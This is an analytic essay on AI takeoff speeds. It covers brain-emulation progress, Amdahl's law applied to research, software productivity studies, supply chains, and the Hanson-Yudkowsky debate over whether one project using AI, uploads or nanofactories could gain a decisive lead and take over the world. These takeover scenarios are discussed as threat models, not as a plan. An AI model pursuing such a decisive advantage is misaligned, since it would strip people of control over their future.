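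According to *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025), researchers at Google and elsewhere mapped the central part of a fruit fly's brain in 2020, with about 25,000 neurons and 20 million connections. By 2024 the FlyWire project had mapped an entire adult fly brain, with about 139,000 neurons. Software did most of the tracing, but scientists and volunteers spent roughly 33 person-years correcting it.

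Projects to map the mouse brain cover only small parts of it. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of about one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with about 200,000 cells and 500 million synapses. Before slicing the tissue, its researchers had recorded the activity of about 75,000 of the neurons while the mouse watched videos. A Google team is now trying to map the mouse hippocampus, a region important for memory.

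A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, over 600,000 times as many as a fly's. At $100 each, mapping them would cost $8.6 trillion, and the true cost would probably be higher, because mammals' neurons are larger and have more complicated shapes. In Hanson's 2008 scenario, dozens of groups start trying once an attempt costs less than a billion dollars. To reach that price, researchers would have to cut the cost another 8,600-fold, to about a cent per neuron. AI could save a lot of money by correcting its own tracing errors, but someone would still have to slice the brain, take the images and store the data. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping even a small mammal's brain would produce up to an exabyte (a million terabytes) of data.

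Inferring how neurons function is harder than tracing their connections. An electron microscope image shows where two neurons meet, but it contains little information about the molecules that determine how strongly one affects the other. AI has recovered some of this information in flies. Eckstein and colleagues (2024) trained a program to identify a neuron's signalling chemical from the appearance of its synapses, and it was right for about 94 per cent of the neurons tested.

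Shiu and colleagues (2024) combined the fly's wiring with such predictions and gave every neuron the same simple rule for firing. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted which neurons make a fly extend its mouthparts to feed. Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) built a network with the wiring of the fly's visual system and trained it to detect movement. After training, many of its cells responded like the corresponding cells in real flies, in agreement with 26 earlier studies.

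Lappalainen's result is especially encouraging for AI-assisted uploading. The researchers had not measured how each neuron behaves, so they filled the gap by training the model to do something that flies do. But the function of this part of a fly's brain is already known, and nobody could write down an equivalent task for the part of a person's brain that stores a particular childhood memory.

A model can also produce the right behavior through the wrong mechanism. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which only has to match a brain's outputs, from an emulation, which must produce them through the same internal causes. The 2026 fly controller could produce perfect walking without being an emulation of a fly. Passive recordings of activity often fit many different models, so to tell a simulation from an emulation, experimenters have to stimulate or silence particular cells in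 living animals and check that the model reacts the same way.

According to *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, whole-brain simulations of the roundworm have only recently begun to work, and only for some behaviours. The roundworm's brain is tiny, so brain size cannot be the only obstacle to emulation. The paper concludes that useful emulations are not imminent.

Running the model is the easiest step for small brains. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) points out that the fly's connectome has fewer neurons and connections than many commercial AI networks. A single graphics chip of the kind that trains AI can simulate it. Researchers have also used large groups of these chips to simulate networks nearly the size of a human brain, but with greatly simplified neurons. Memory and the speed at which chips exchange data now limit such simulations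 more than processing power does.

More capable AI could still make a big difference, partly because so few people do this work. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 including related fields. AI systems that did the work of a few thousand good neuroscientists would multiply the field's workforce several times over. They could correct traced neurons around the clock, fit models to every published recording and choose the most informative experiments. The case for a fast link is stronger here than for assemblers, because much of the work is data analysis.

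Somebody still has to collect the data, and that would take longer. No method has yet recorded every spike from more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect recording to lag behind mapping for the foreseeable future. They recommend learning which biological details matter in worms, young zebrafish and flies while other teams develop tools for mammals. Some of these experiments can run in parallel, but a surprising result in one animal may require researchers to revise the model for all of them. Better instruments, such as Eth's nanoscale probes, would help. A capable AI could plausibly reduce decades of work to several years, but no current evidence suggests it could finish in months.

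### Would anyone still pay for uploads?

AI could also delay uploads by making them less profitable. Hanson argued in 1994 that "without A.I., uploads should be productive workers", so investors would pay to create them. In his 2008 scenario, a company starts selling uploads when they cost less to run than a human worker's wages. If AI already does the same jobs more cheaply, the company has to undercut AI instead.

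Uploads would find it difficult to compete with synthetic AI. An upload of an accountant has to simulate the parts of the brain that control balance and hunger as well as the parts used for tax law. An AI needs only what the job requires, and its developers can redesign it to use less computing. An upload could compete by offering something AI could not learn, such as a surgeon's physical skill or a negotiator's judgement, but that advantage shrinks as AI improves.

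Zanichelli and colleagues mention other reasons to want uploads: understanding the brain, testing treatments for neurological illness, and building AI with a structure like ours, which might make it easier to align with human values. Some people, like den Otter in 1999, want to become uploads themselves. AI may reduce this demand too, by offering an inexpensive imitation. An AI trained on someone's diary could copy their style and opinions, though it would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentioned. A grieving family might accept the imitation, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who hoped to survive death.

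AI would therefore lower both the cost of an upload and the income from one. Even if it made mapping a thousand times cheaper, a human brain would still cost about $8.6 billion to map. An investor might pay that for a share of the world's labour market, but it would be a very large grant for medical research. AI should discourage investment in uploads most when it can replace most workers but cannot yet make brain research cheap. A superintelligence, or whoever controlled it, could make uploads without expecting a profit.

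AI forecasts suggest that uploads will face this competition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that prediction markets and models based on computing trends now place artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the 2030s. It defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. The latest large survey of researchers it cites gave a median date of 2047 for a similar milestone.

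Experts once disagreed sharply about whether uploads might be the route to human-level AI. Müller and Bostrom asked several groups which research approaches might contribute most to human-level AI, and let them choose more than one. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* reports that 46 per cent of participants from conferences on artificial general intelligence chose whole brain emulation, compared with none of the respondents from a list of the 100 most cited AI authors.

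*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025 about "digital minds", meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. The survey covered only digital minds with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare. The participants were 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise. Their median estimates of the chance that such minds would exist were 20 per cent by 2030, 50 per cent by 2050 and 65 per cent by 2100.

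The participants thought brain simulations were the type of system most likely to be capable of experience in principle, but that the first digital mind would most likely be an AI based on machine learning. Presumably they expected brain simulations to take longer to build.

Of the participants, 89 per cent also thought digital minds were unlikely to arrive before AGI. Uploads could still come first under that answer, because an upload as capable as a person would arguably count as AGI. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably includes too many people who consider digital minds likely or important. For many later questions, they also told participants to assume that the first digital mind was a machine-learning system created by 2040. The forecast that digital minds could match the welfare capacity of a billion people within five years therefore applies to that scenario and is not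 an estimate of how quickly uploads would multiply.

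## Can faster thinking make research faster in proportion?

The fast links in the bootstrapping argument assume that if minds run a thousand times faster, discoveries come roughly a thousand times faster. This is a much stronger claim than that faster thinking helps, which hardly anyone denies. Running a mind a thousand times faster is also different from having a thousand times as many researchers. If every step of a project depends on the one before, one person thinking a thousand times faster could finish a year's work in nine hours, provided nothing outside their head made them wait, but a thousand people working at normal speed could not.

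### The 1998 exchange

Hanson writes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and the argument moved to the Extropians list for two weeks in September 1998.

*Technological Singularity* compares how quickly animals and people solve problems. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection, which has to test everything in the real world. People can simulate the world in their heads and ask "what if", so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge expected machines that ran such simulations even faster to bring another change of the same size.

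On the list, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) argued over Hanson's paraphrase of this idea: "'Progress' rates increase with the speed of the processors involved." Hanson measured progress by economic growth. He objected that progress had sped up greatly over the last hundred thousand years although brains ran no faster, and that it had not sped up much over the last century although computer processors had become far faster. Even if the paraphrase were true, he added, someone would still have to say how much extra progress a given increase in speed would bring.

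The objection about brains shows only that progress can speed up for other reasons. The objection about computers is more serious, because processors did get faster and the expected result did not follow.

Finney thought the paraphrase made the relationship sound too simple. He suspected that simulation makes little difference below some threshold, and in 1998 the world's computers may still have been below it. But he found the assumption of proportion plausible if computers had problem-solving methods as good as people's. If their computing power then reached thousands, then millions, then billions of times humanity's total, problem-solving ability would plausibly grow by a similar factor. Even then, he expected new ideas to leave the laboratories far faster than society could take them up.

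Hanson replied that this was nothing new, since there had always been more ideas than anyone could implement. Even using Finney's measure, he estimated a doubling time of perhaps two years, which he doubted was fast enough for Vinge. Doubling in two years would still be extraordinary, because an economy growing at 4 per cent a year takes about 18 years to double.

Hanson said that the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth was in an essay by Yudkowsky. In it, computers as capable as people take over hardware research. They need two years to double their own speed, then one year, then six months, and so on, so their speed becomes infinite after four years. Hanson objected that the human population had tripled since 1930 without a matching change in how fast hardware improved. He also did not expect that doubling the number of hardware researchers next year would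 halve the time hardware takes to double in speed. Yudkowsky replied that the scenario was not plausible and that he had meant it to illustrate positive feedback. He still expected a singularity between an hour and a year after the first AI with better-than-human scientific ability.

Vinge did not defend the paraphrase. He reduced his position to the claims that superhuman intelligence was plausible and that people would find the progress it made harder to understand. Neither claim is about speed. Hanson stopped trying to keep the discussion on Vinge's argument. Vinge still thought a very hard takeoff was the most likely outcome, but he thought the second most likely was no singularity at all, because nobody would learn to manage complex software. In his written replies, he described a rule that might explain such a failure, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", which says that the best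 possible software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. If a computer ten times as powerful adds one unit of effectiveness, a computer a thousand times as powerful adds only three. Vinge did not claim that the rule was true.

Damien Sullivan, another member, came closest to explaining why faster computers had changed so little. Engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next, and he saw no reason for this feedback loop to become explosive. In what he called a crude model, a thinker comes up with scenarios, evaluates them and remembers them. People had moved much of the remembering to paper and much of the evaluating to computers, but they still had to come up with the scenarios themselves. On this account, faster processors had sped up only one part of thinking, so Hanson's evidence doesn't show what would happen if every part sped up.

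### The thinkism dispute

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, attacked the assumption in "Thinkism", a 2008 post on his blog The Technium, by asking about the parts of research that are not thinking. The title is his name for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He quoted a scenario, similar to Yudkowsky's later one about mail-order proteins, in which a new AI works out protein folding in a few hours and has a working nanodevice in about two days. Kelly predicted that "not much" would happen the day after such an AI appeared.

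Kelly argued that nobody could work out how cells age by reading everything already published, because much of the necessary data does not exist yet. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Experiments on living things take days, months or years. A simulated cell can run faster than a real one, but researchers still have to check the simulation against experiments on real cells, which take as long as before. Kelly did expect AI to speed up discovery, perhaps significantly.

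Evidence from protein folding has since supported both sides. In 2020 the AI company DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurements that can take months or years. But DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 structures that experimenters had measured over five decades, so its ability to replace many future experiments depended on those earlier ones.

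*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, argues that people often fail to use what they already have. Ancient civilisations had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, yet as far as anyone knows nobody flew in one until 1783. In one study, half the participants recognised Napoleon from a portrait of 6 by 7 pixels, so a mind with the right methods may need surprisingly little data. The reply also denies that experiments have a fixed pace, since researchers can run them faster or more efficiently, do many at once, or choose more useful ones. One automated machine tests 1,536 compounds simultaneously, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. By the reply's own rough estimate, innovation during the Second World War went three to four times as fast as before, although nature's processes had not changed.

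The balloon is a good example of a shortage of thought, but it is easy to pick with hindsight. We remember the neglected idea that worked, not the equally promising ones that would have failed if tried. The wartime example supports a speed-up of several times, but it required enormous spending as well as harder thinking. *Think Twice* also accepts that researchers would need physical experiments to verify their models. The two sides therefore disagree about how much experimental work is left once the thinking is as good as it can be, and neither gives a numerical estimate.

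### Amdahl's law

In 1967, the computer designer Gene Amdahl made an argument that shows why the number matters. It concerned computers that speed up only part of a job, but the same arithmetic applies to research.

Suppose a project takes one unit of time. A share *p* of it is thinking, and the remaining 1 − *p* is everything else, such as building equipment, running experiments and waiting for deliveries. If thinking becomes *s* times faster, it takes *p*/*s*, while the rest still takes 1 − *p*. Dividing the old time by the new time gives:

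speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

With *p* = 0.8 and *s* = 1,000, the new time is 0.2 + 0.0008 = 0.2008, so the project goes about 5 times faster. In a ten-year project, the eight years of thinking shrink to about three days, but the two years of other work remain. The table gives the result for other values.

| Share of the project that is thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | 1,000 times faster | 1,000,000 times faster |
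|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 500 | 999 |

If thinking takes up a fraction *p* of research time, faster thinking can never speed up research by more than a factor of 1/(1 − *p*). For a mind running at a thousand times normal speed to make research 500 times faster, everything except thinking must take up no more than 0.1 per cent of the original research time, or less than nine hours in a year.

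The formula also assumes that thinking and experiments never overlap, but many researchers plan the next experiment while the current one is running. Some of their thinking therefore adds no time to the research, so faster thinking saves less time than the formula suggests.

Amdahl's law offers a simple answer to Hanson's puzzle about computers. If calculation used to take a tenth of research time, even infinitely fast calculation would make research only 11 per cent faster. An AI or upload that sped up every kind of thinking could do much better, but how much depends on *p*, which is close to 1 in pure mathematics and much lower in a trial that follows patients for five years. The figure of 0.8 is an illustration, not a measurement.

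### When the experiments change too

People set the present value of *p* by working in ways that suit slow, expensive thinkers. Researchers who could think almost for free would work differently. If they also cut the time for everything else by a factor *r*, the formula becomes:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*)/*r* + *p*/*s*)

If *p* stays at 0.8 and *s* at 1,000, a technology that is thirty years of ordinary research away arrives in six years with no change in the experiments. If experimental work takes a quarter of the time, it arrives in about eighteen months. To get it within a month, the researchers would have to cut experimental work to about a hundredth of its original length. Fairly slow experiments are therefore compatible with the middle claim, which allows a few years, but not with Brown's timetable of days.

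Running experiments in parallel saves the most time when they do not depend on one another. If a laboratory has a hundred compounds to test for a week each, a hundred sets of equipment can reduce about two years of work to a week. Saving time is much harder when each result determines the next experiment. Suppose a project needs 100 such rounds, each lasting a week with ten possible results. A laboratory could run all ten possible follow-ups before it knew which one it needed. Completing three rounds in a week would take 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 experiments, and the project would last 34 weeks. Completing six rounds in a week would take 111,111 experiments. Parallel work can therefore speed up this kind of research modestly, but each additional round completed in the same week requires about ten times as many experiments.

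Simulation removes the wait for experiments where the model is reliable. Engineers already design bridges without building trial versions, because they know the relevant physics and can calculate with it. *Think Twice* predicts that powerful computers will extend this to biology, as each verified part of a model becomes something a fast mind can reuse without testing it again. This is a reasonable picture of a mature science, but in a new one, such as mechanosynthesis, researchers still need experiments to learn which parts of the model to trust.

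Choosing better experiments may be the biggest opportunity. *Think Twice* suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one learns from a thousand. In an ideal case, where there are 1,000 possible explanations and every experiment rules out half of those remaining, ten experiments are enough, whereas testing the explanations one by one would take about 500 on average. AI protein design has already achieved a gain of this kind for one narrow step. But good experimenters already try to choose tests that rule out a lot, and many real experiments give ambiguous answers.

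Faster thinking also makes it sensible to think more about each experiment. In the ten-year project, researchers could do ten times as much thinking as before and still finish that thinking in 29 days. If this let them avoid half the experimental work, the project would take about 13 months, making it nine times faster than the original instead of five. The gain depends heavily on how easily thought can replace experiments.

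### Measurements in software

AI has taken over a larger share of the work in software than in any other field, but early studies found that its effect on output was small or negative. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (*Who is using AI to code?*, 2026) trained a program to recognise AI-written code in more than 30 million contributions by about 160,000 developers. They estimated that AI wrote 29 per cent of new Python functions in the United States, and that this had raised developers' quarterly output by 3.6 per cent. In a randomised trial of early-2025 tools by the research organisation METR, 16 experienced open-source developers took 19 per cent longer to complete tasks when they could use AI.

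Later tools have done better. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to double their output within a year. The measure of output was merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues review before it goes into the program. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and accounted for general trends using colleagues whose AI use had not changed.

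Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer adopted AI and kept rising with use. The company came close to its target in the tenth month. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain, and the added pull requests were larger than before, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces. But each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests. Automated review came to cover more than human review did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. Developers later had to undo the same share of changes as before, so the number of undone changes rose with output.

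By the end, the company was labelling about 90 per cent of its pull requests as AI-authored, but its output had only doubled. If AI had reduced the time spent writing code to zero and changed nothing else, Amdahl's law would imply that writing code had taken half the total time. The company also changed other things, including review, so this estimate is rough. The size of AI's effect is uncertain too, because developers chose when to adopt it and how heavily to use it. The company paid for unlimited use of the tools, and He and colleagues regard its results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

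In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied the later stages of software development. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the estimated output of developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

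| What they counted | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

So more than seventeen times as much code led to only 30 per cent more releases. Some of this difference may come from the measures, since AI can write long-winded code and one release can contain any number of improvements. But Demirer and colleagues also found more new apps in four large app marketplaces, with no increase in total use.

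They explain the pattern with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows it. This number describes how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, and zero would mean not at all. A standard formula shows what 0.25 implies. Let *C* be the amount of code and *H* the human effort, both starting at 1 and equally important:

output = (½*C*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

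If *C* becomes infinite while *H* stays at 1, output rises to only 1.26. Output would double under Amdahl's formula, which has the same form with every exponent equal to −1. The increase is larger because, under that formula, people can move all the time they save on one step into the others.

### Laboratories and AI research

Software is an unusually easy case for AI because a developer can test a new program in minutes and copy it for almost nothing. Demirer and colleagues warn that their figures may not apply elsewhere. The best evidence on laboratory work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial in which Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Both groups could use the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the central series of laboratory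 tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did somewhat better at most individual tasks. In cell culture, for example, 69 per cent succeeded compared with 55 per cent, though this difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

In the trial, good advice from mid-2025 models did not quickly give beginners the practical skills of a laboratory worker. The trial is much weaker evidence about experts, newer models or robots. It also did not test whether faster thinking makes a capable team's discoveries proportionally faster.

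AI research is an intermediate case. Its experiments run on computers, but training a large model can take months, and a researcher who thinks faster still has to wait for the result. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on leading AI developers to estimate how well researchers' effort can replace computing power. The two were good substitutes in one version of their model, but hardly substitutes in another that accounted for the growing size of the most advanced experiments. The data do not yet show which version is right. Researchers can avoid part of the wait by testing ideas on small models, if the results also hold for large ones.

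The software measurements probably overstate what today's AI can do in chemistry or neuroscience, because a larger share of the work there is physical. But they may understate what a sufficiently capable AI or a team of fast uploads could do. The bottlenecks in software are mostly human, such as reviewers who cannot keep up, and these systems could take over the reviewing too. An elasticity of 0.25 measured with people still in the process therefore can't be used to predict how research would go without them.

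Full automation would not remove the physical delays, which differ between chemistry and neuroscience. Many chemical reactions finish within hours, and a laboratory can run thousands at once in tiny volumes, so a fast mind with enough equipment could learn a lot of chemistry in a month. Experiments on living brains are harder to speed up. A mouse takes about ten weeks to go from conception to breeding age, so an experiment that needs five generations takes about a year, however many mice the laboratory keeps.

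## Can one project obtain the resources it needs?

A laboratory needs a thousand sets of equipment to run a thousand experiments at once, and the minds that plan the experiments need chips and electricity. In most local takeoff scenarios, the leading project already has these resources or makes them itself. In his 1999 list, Sandberg questioned whether an AI could gain access to an automated laboratory, but access would not be enough, because laboratories buy their instruments, chemicals and spare parts from other companies.

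### Hanson's case against self-sufficiency

In *Dreams of Autarky*, Hanson (1999) argued that futurists expect an unrealistic amount of autarky, or self-sufficiency. Small tribes once made nearly everything they used. People today buy goods from distant factories, which buy parts from other factories, and this specialisation has made them far richer than their ancestors. Hanson thought futurists forget this and imagine future groups as tribes with better tools. His examples included space colonies, nanofactories and local takeoff.

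Hanson wrote that a local takeoff assumes "a very powerful but autonomous area of technology". A small group has to be able to keep advancing in that area without waiting for progress elsewhere, and those advances have to be enough for the group to take over the world. He knew of no such technology. Smaller computer chips, for instance, keep getting harder to design, but a richer world can afford to spend more on the problem, and a group that cut itself off would lose that help.

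Hanson's argument from trade is much better than his speculative idea about tribes, which might explain why futurists believe in local takeoff but doesn't show that they are wrong. Isolated groups become more capable over time, but so do groups that trade, and Hanson expected the traders to stay ahead. He accepted that self-sufficiency is physically possible, but suspected that people would seldom find it worthwhile. An exception would need a technology that made most outside goods unnecessary, and a nanofactory is the obvious candidate.

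### A nanofactory may need AI first

Hanson doubted that control over atoms would be enough to make such a factory. A general nanofactory would have to take any design, set up production, check quality, deal with waste and recover from errors, all in one device and without people. Hanson thought this would require AI far more advanced than any that existed in 2001, when he last revised the essay.

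If he is right, a general nanofactory requires both atomic control and advanced AI. Suppose atomic control arrives in 2040 and good enough AI in 2060. Nanofactories might then appear soon after 2060, and AI would seem to have produced them almost at once, even though chemists had finished the slow work on atomic control twenty years earlier. If the dates were reversed, there might be a twenty-year gap between the AI and nanofactories. A short gap would therefore not prove that AI was enough to produce them.

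Like Fabulich's argument from 2000, this counts against the strong claim, because a general nanofactory could not come first. A more specialised assembler still could, and it might help AI by making better chips, but a project would still depend on its suppliers.

AI has improved greatly since 2001, so atomic control may now be the more distant requirement. If so, AI could come first and nanotechnology could follow, but how long afterward would depend on the laboratory work.

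Hanson's *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios* later separated five assumptions that people often treat as one. Each scenario adds an assumption to those before it.

| Assumption | What it means |
|---|---|
| Atomic precision | Manufacturers can put some atoms where they want them |
| General plants | Plants that make many products from a few inputs replace most specialised ones |
| Local production | Small general plants in or near homes do most manufacturing, almost without human help |
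| Over-capacity | These plants are so fast and cheap that they are usually idle |
| Self-reproduction | A plant can copy itself in much less than a year |

The mechanosynthesis experiments of 2025 and 2026 support only the first assumption, and only for a few reactions. The other assumptions depend on more than chemistry. For example, a general plant has to be cheap enough to compete with specialised plants that use less time, energy and material. General-purpose computers outcompeted specialised signal processors in a similar way, but Hanson did not assume that general-purpose factories would do the same.

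### Absorbing the supply chain

In his November 2008 post "Total Nano Domination", Yudkowsky described how nanotechnology could let a group stop depending on others. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the post with some of the replies.

Yudkowsky pointed out that people use computers to design better computers, yet no company or country has turned an early lead into control of the world. He thought one reason was that a group improving its software still has to buy chips and electricity from others. It can't make those suppliers improve faster, so its progress compounds only through the work it does itself.

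A molecular factory could supply much more of what a project needs. Atoms of an element are identical, so the environment contains what Yudkowsky called an unlimited supply of perfectly machined spare parts. If the factory could also make solar cells, it could supply its own energy. Yudkowsky imagined sending a modern computer back to 1950. Even the Soviet Union probably could not have used it to take over the world, because nobody could have made more computers like it without a chip industry. A molecular factory with a library of advanced designs might be enough to take over the world, since it could make more molecular factories.

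He then considered a race among a hundred groups in which one succeeds a week early. Freitas had calculated that some self-copying machines could spread across the Earth in two days, well within that week. Yudkowsky pointed out that spreading the machines would not by itself give their owner control. The owner would still need weapons or surveillance devices, and designing those could take much longer than a week.

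He also doubted that anyone would get self-replication all at once. A machine might make 25 per cent of its own parts, then 50, 90 and 99 per cent, and still need "one last expensive computer chip". By the time one country had machines that copied themselves from raw materials in the environment, others would have machines that copied themselves from prepared ingredients. Older weapons, including nuclear missiles, would still deter an attack.

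However, a lead of only nine percentage points in self-replication could give a country a large advantage. Suppose buying all the parts for a machine costs $1,000, and the parts it makes for itself are almost free. At 90 per cent self-replication, each new machine needs $100 of bought parts. At 99 per cent it needs $10, so the same budget pays for ten times as many machines.

But the chip that the machines can't make still limits their growth. If the only supplier makes a million chips a year, the world can add at most a million machines a year, even if each machine could make the rest of itself in an hour. Their number grows steadily instead of doubling. To add machines faster, the owners have to either persuade the supplier to expand or learn to make the chip themselves.

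Yudkowsky accepted a gradual path mainly because design is difficult. He thought Drexler's *Nanosystems* made properly cautious assumptions everywhere except in debugging, where it assumed that a broken part fails visibly, immediately and without damaging anything else. Real faults are often hidden or delayed, or damage other parts. The mechanosynthesis experimenters took an image each time, so they could see when a failed step had damaged the surface, but a fast assembler might not have time to do that.

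Software is another reason for caution. Programmers control every bit in a computer, but Yudkowsky observed that it took millions of them to make computers do what people want. AI now does some of that work, but a project with perfect manufacturing would still have to find out whether its designs worked.

### Uploads with a one-day lead

In the second half of his post, Yudkowsky supposes that the world gets through this gradual stage safely. Many countries with mature nanotechnology are trading designs and racing to make uploads. One country gets its uploads working well enough to do research a day before anyone else, while its rivals' uploads still have seizures and memory faults.

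These first uploads run at 10,000 times human speed because nanocomputers are already available. One hour gives each of them 10,000 hours, or about 1.1 years, of subjective time. Yudkowsky imagined that they would use that time to repair themselves and become ten times faster, then do the same again in the next hour. The last row of the table assumes that they stay at a million times human speed for the rest of the day.

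| Part of the one-day lead | Speed compared with a person | Subjective time for each upload |
|---|---|---|
| First hour | 10,000 times | 1.1 years |
| Second hour | 100,000 times | 11.4 years |
| Remaining 22 hours | 1,000,000 times | About 2,500 years |

Most of the advantage comes from the assumed increases in speed. Without them, each upload would get about 27 years of thought in the full day. That is still a very large lead, but the rivals would get the same 27 years the next day. The story also works only if uploads can figure out how to make themselves ten times faster after a year of thought, without any experiment that takes longer than an hour.

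The country could publish its improvements and let everyone catch up, but it would have to trust that none of its partners was hiding a trick that ran uploads ten times faster. In a second version, the leading team has only fifty minutes, which is nearly a year at 10,000 times human speed. A 50 per cent improvement in speed gives it almost half a year more, which it uses to find further improvements.

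None of this works if uploads arrive while computers are slow. At a hundredth of human speed, a one-day lead gives an upload about 14 minutes of thought, and even a one-year lead gives it less than four days. Rival teams would have time to make working uploads as computers gradually improved, before anyone's uploads were fast. The one exception Yudkowsky allowed was that slow uploads might find a way to increase their intelligence very quickly.

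The danger therefore depends on the order in which the technologies arrive. Nanotechnology has to come first and create a hardware overhang, and uploads then have to start working suddenly. This conflicts with the strong claim that order hardly matters.

Yudkowsky did not expect any of it to happen. He thought someone with computers that powerful would use brute force to make an AI that did not share human values, and that the world would end soon afterwards. He told the upload story to show that races become less stable as competitors take over more of their own supply chains. Today, a laboratory that improves a battery by 50 per cent may wait years for a factory to make it. If every army could rebuild its weapons within minutes, news of the same improvement could start an international crisis.

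### Hanson's replies

Hanson first asked whether the story assumed factories that could make everything on site and double in much less than a day. Yudkowsky answered that the amount of manufacturing was not the important part, and that about a cubic metre of nanocomputers and a megawatt of electricity might be enough for the uploads. A megawatt would power about 50,000 human brains, so computers no more efficient than brains could run only five uploads at 10,000 times human speed. His answer therefore requires either computers much more efficient than brains or a very small research team.

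Hanson then reposted parts of his 1999 essay, and the two discussed automation. Yudkowsky expected people to automate nanotechnology heavily because it involves so many operations, but he thought they would do this gradually. Hanson agreed, but pointed out that automated production need not be local. Different groups could each automate a different kind of part and ship the parts to each other.

Yudkowsky offered computing as a counterexample. Although sending data was extremely cheap, an ordinary computer did most calculations on its own general-purpose chips instead of sending them to distant specialised machines. The example looks weaker now that people who use advanced AI mostly send their requests to distant data centres full of specialised chips. This change supports Hanson's doubt that anyone knew whether production would specialise, though it does not show that molecular factories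 would.

Two days later, Hanson warned that talk of a decisive lead could cause the conflict it predicted. A group that believes its rivals want total victory will stop sharing technology, and its rivals then have good reason to do the same. Yudkowsky replied by describing three possibilities:

- Technology advances smoothly enough that nobody dominates, even without sharing.
- One group can dominate if everyone keeps secrets, but not if they share.
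- One group can make a sudden advance large enough to dominate even after everyone has shared.

Expectations can decide the outcome only in the middle case. Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology probably fit that case and AI fit the last one. The two men were therefore closer on nanotechnology than the title of his post suggests. Hanson also accepted that uploads could make one group enormously rich if it made the final breakthrough when computers were already cheap enough to run uploads for far less than human wages, but he did not think this had to lead to conquest.

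The remaining dispute was mainly about how fast an AI could improve. In the post "Stuck In Throat", Hanson wrote that he found it hardest to believe that an AI could improve at a rate such as doubling every hour. He saw that everything else depended on this, because the process would then take less time than the usual gap between competing teams, and less time than they need to react.

This is because, when two groups grow at the same rate, the one that starts earlier has 2^(*L*/*D*) times the output of the other, where *L* is its lead and *D* is the time output takes to double. The bottom row uses Hanson's figure for the world economy's doubling time over roughly the last century.

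| Doubling time | One-day lead | One-week lead | Three-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2 times | 128 times | More than the Earth could support |
| 1 week | 1.1 times | 2 times | About 8,000 times |
| 1 year | 1.002 times | 1.01 times | 1.2 times |
| 15 years | 1.0001 times | 1.001 times | 1.01 times |

The formula leaves out trade, theft and imitation, which would help the followers, and war, which could help either side. But it shows that a lead of a few weeks matters only if growth is hundreds of times faster than it is now. Hanson added that the advantage from self-reproducing factories would depend on how expensive production was just before they arrived. If rivals could already make nearly everything cheaply, the advantage would be smaller.

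### What AI developers buy in 2026

AI developers are far from self-sufficient. A single company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes most of the best AI chips. *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026) reported that Nvidia and other chip designers were still short of both manufacturing and packaging capacity in July. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported the same shortages in September, when Nvidia and Apple held most of the capacity.

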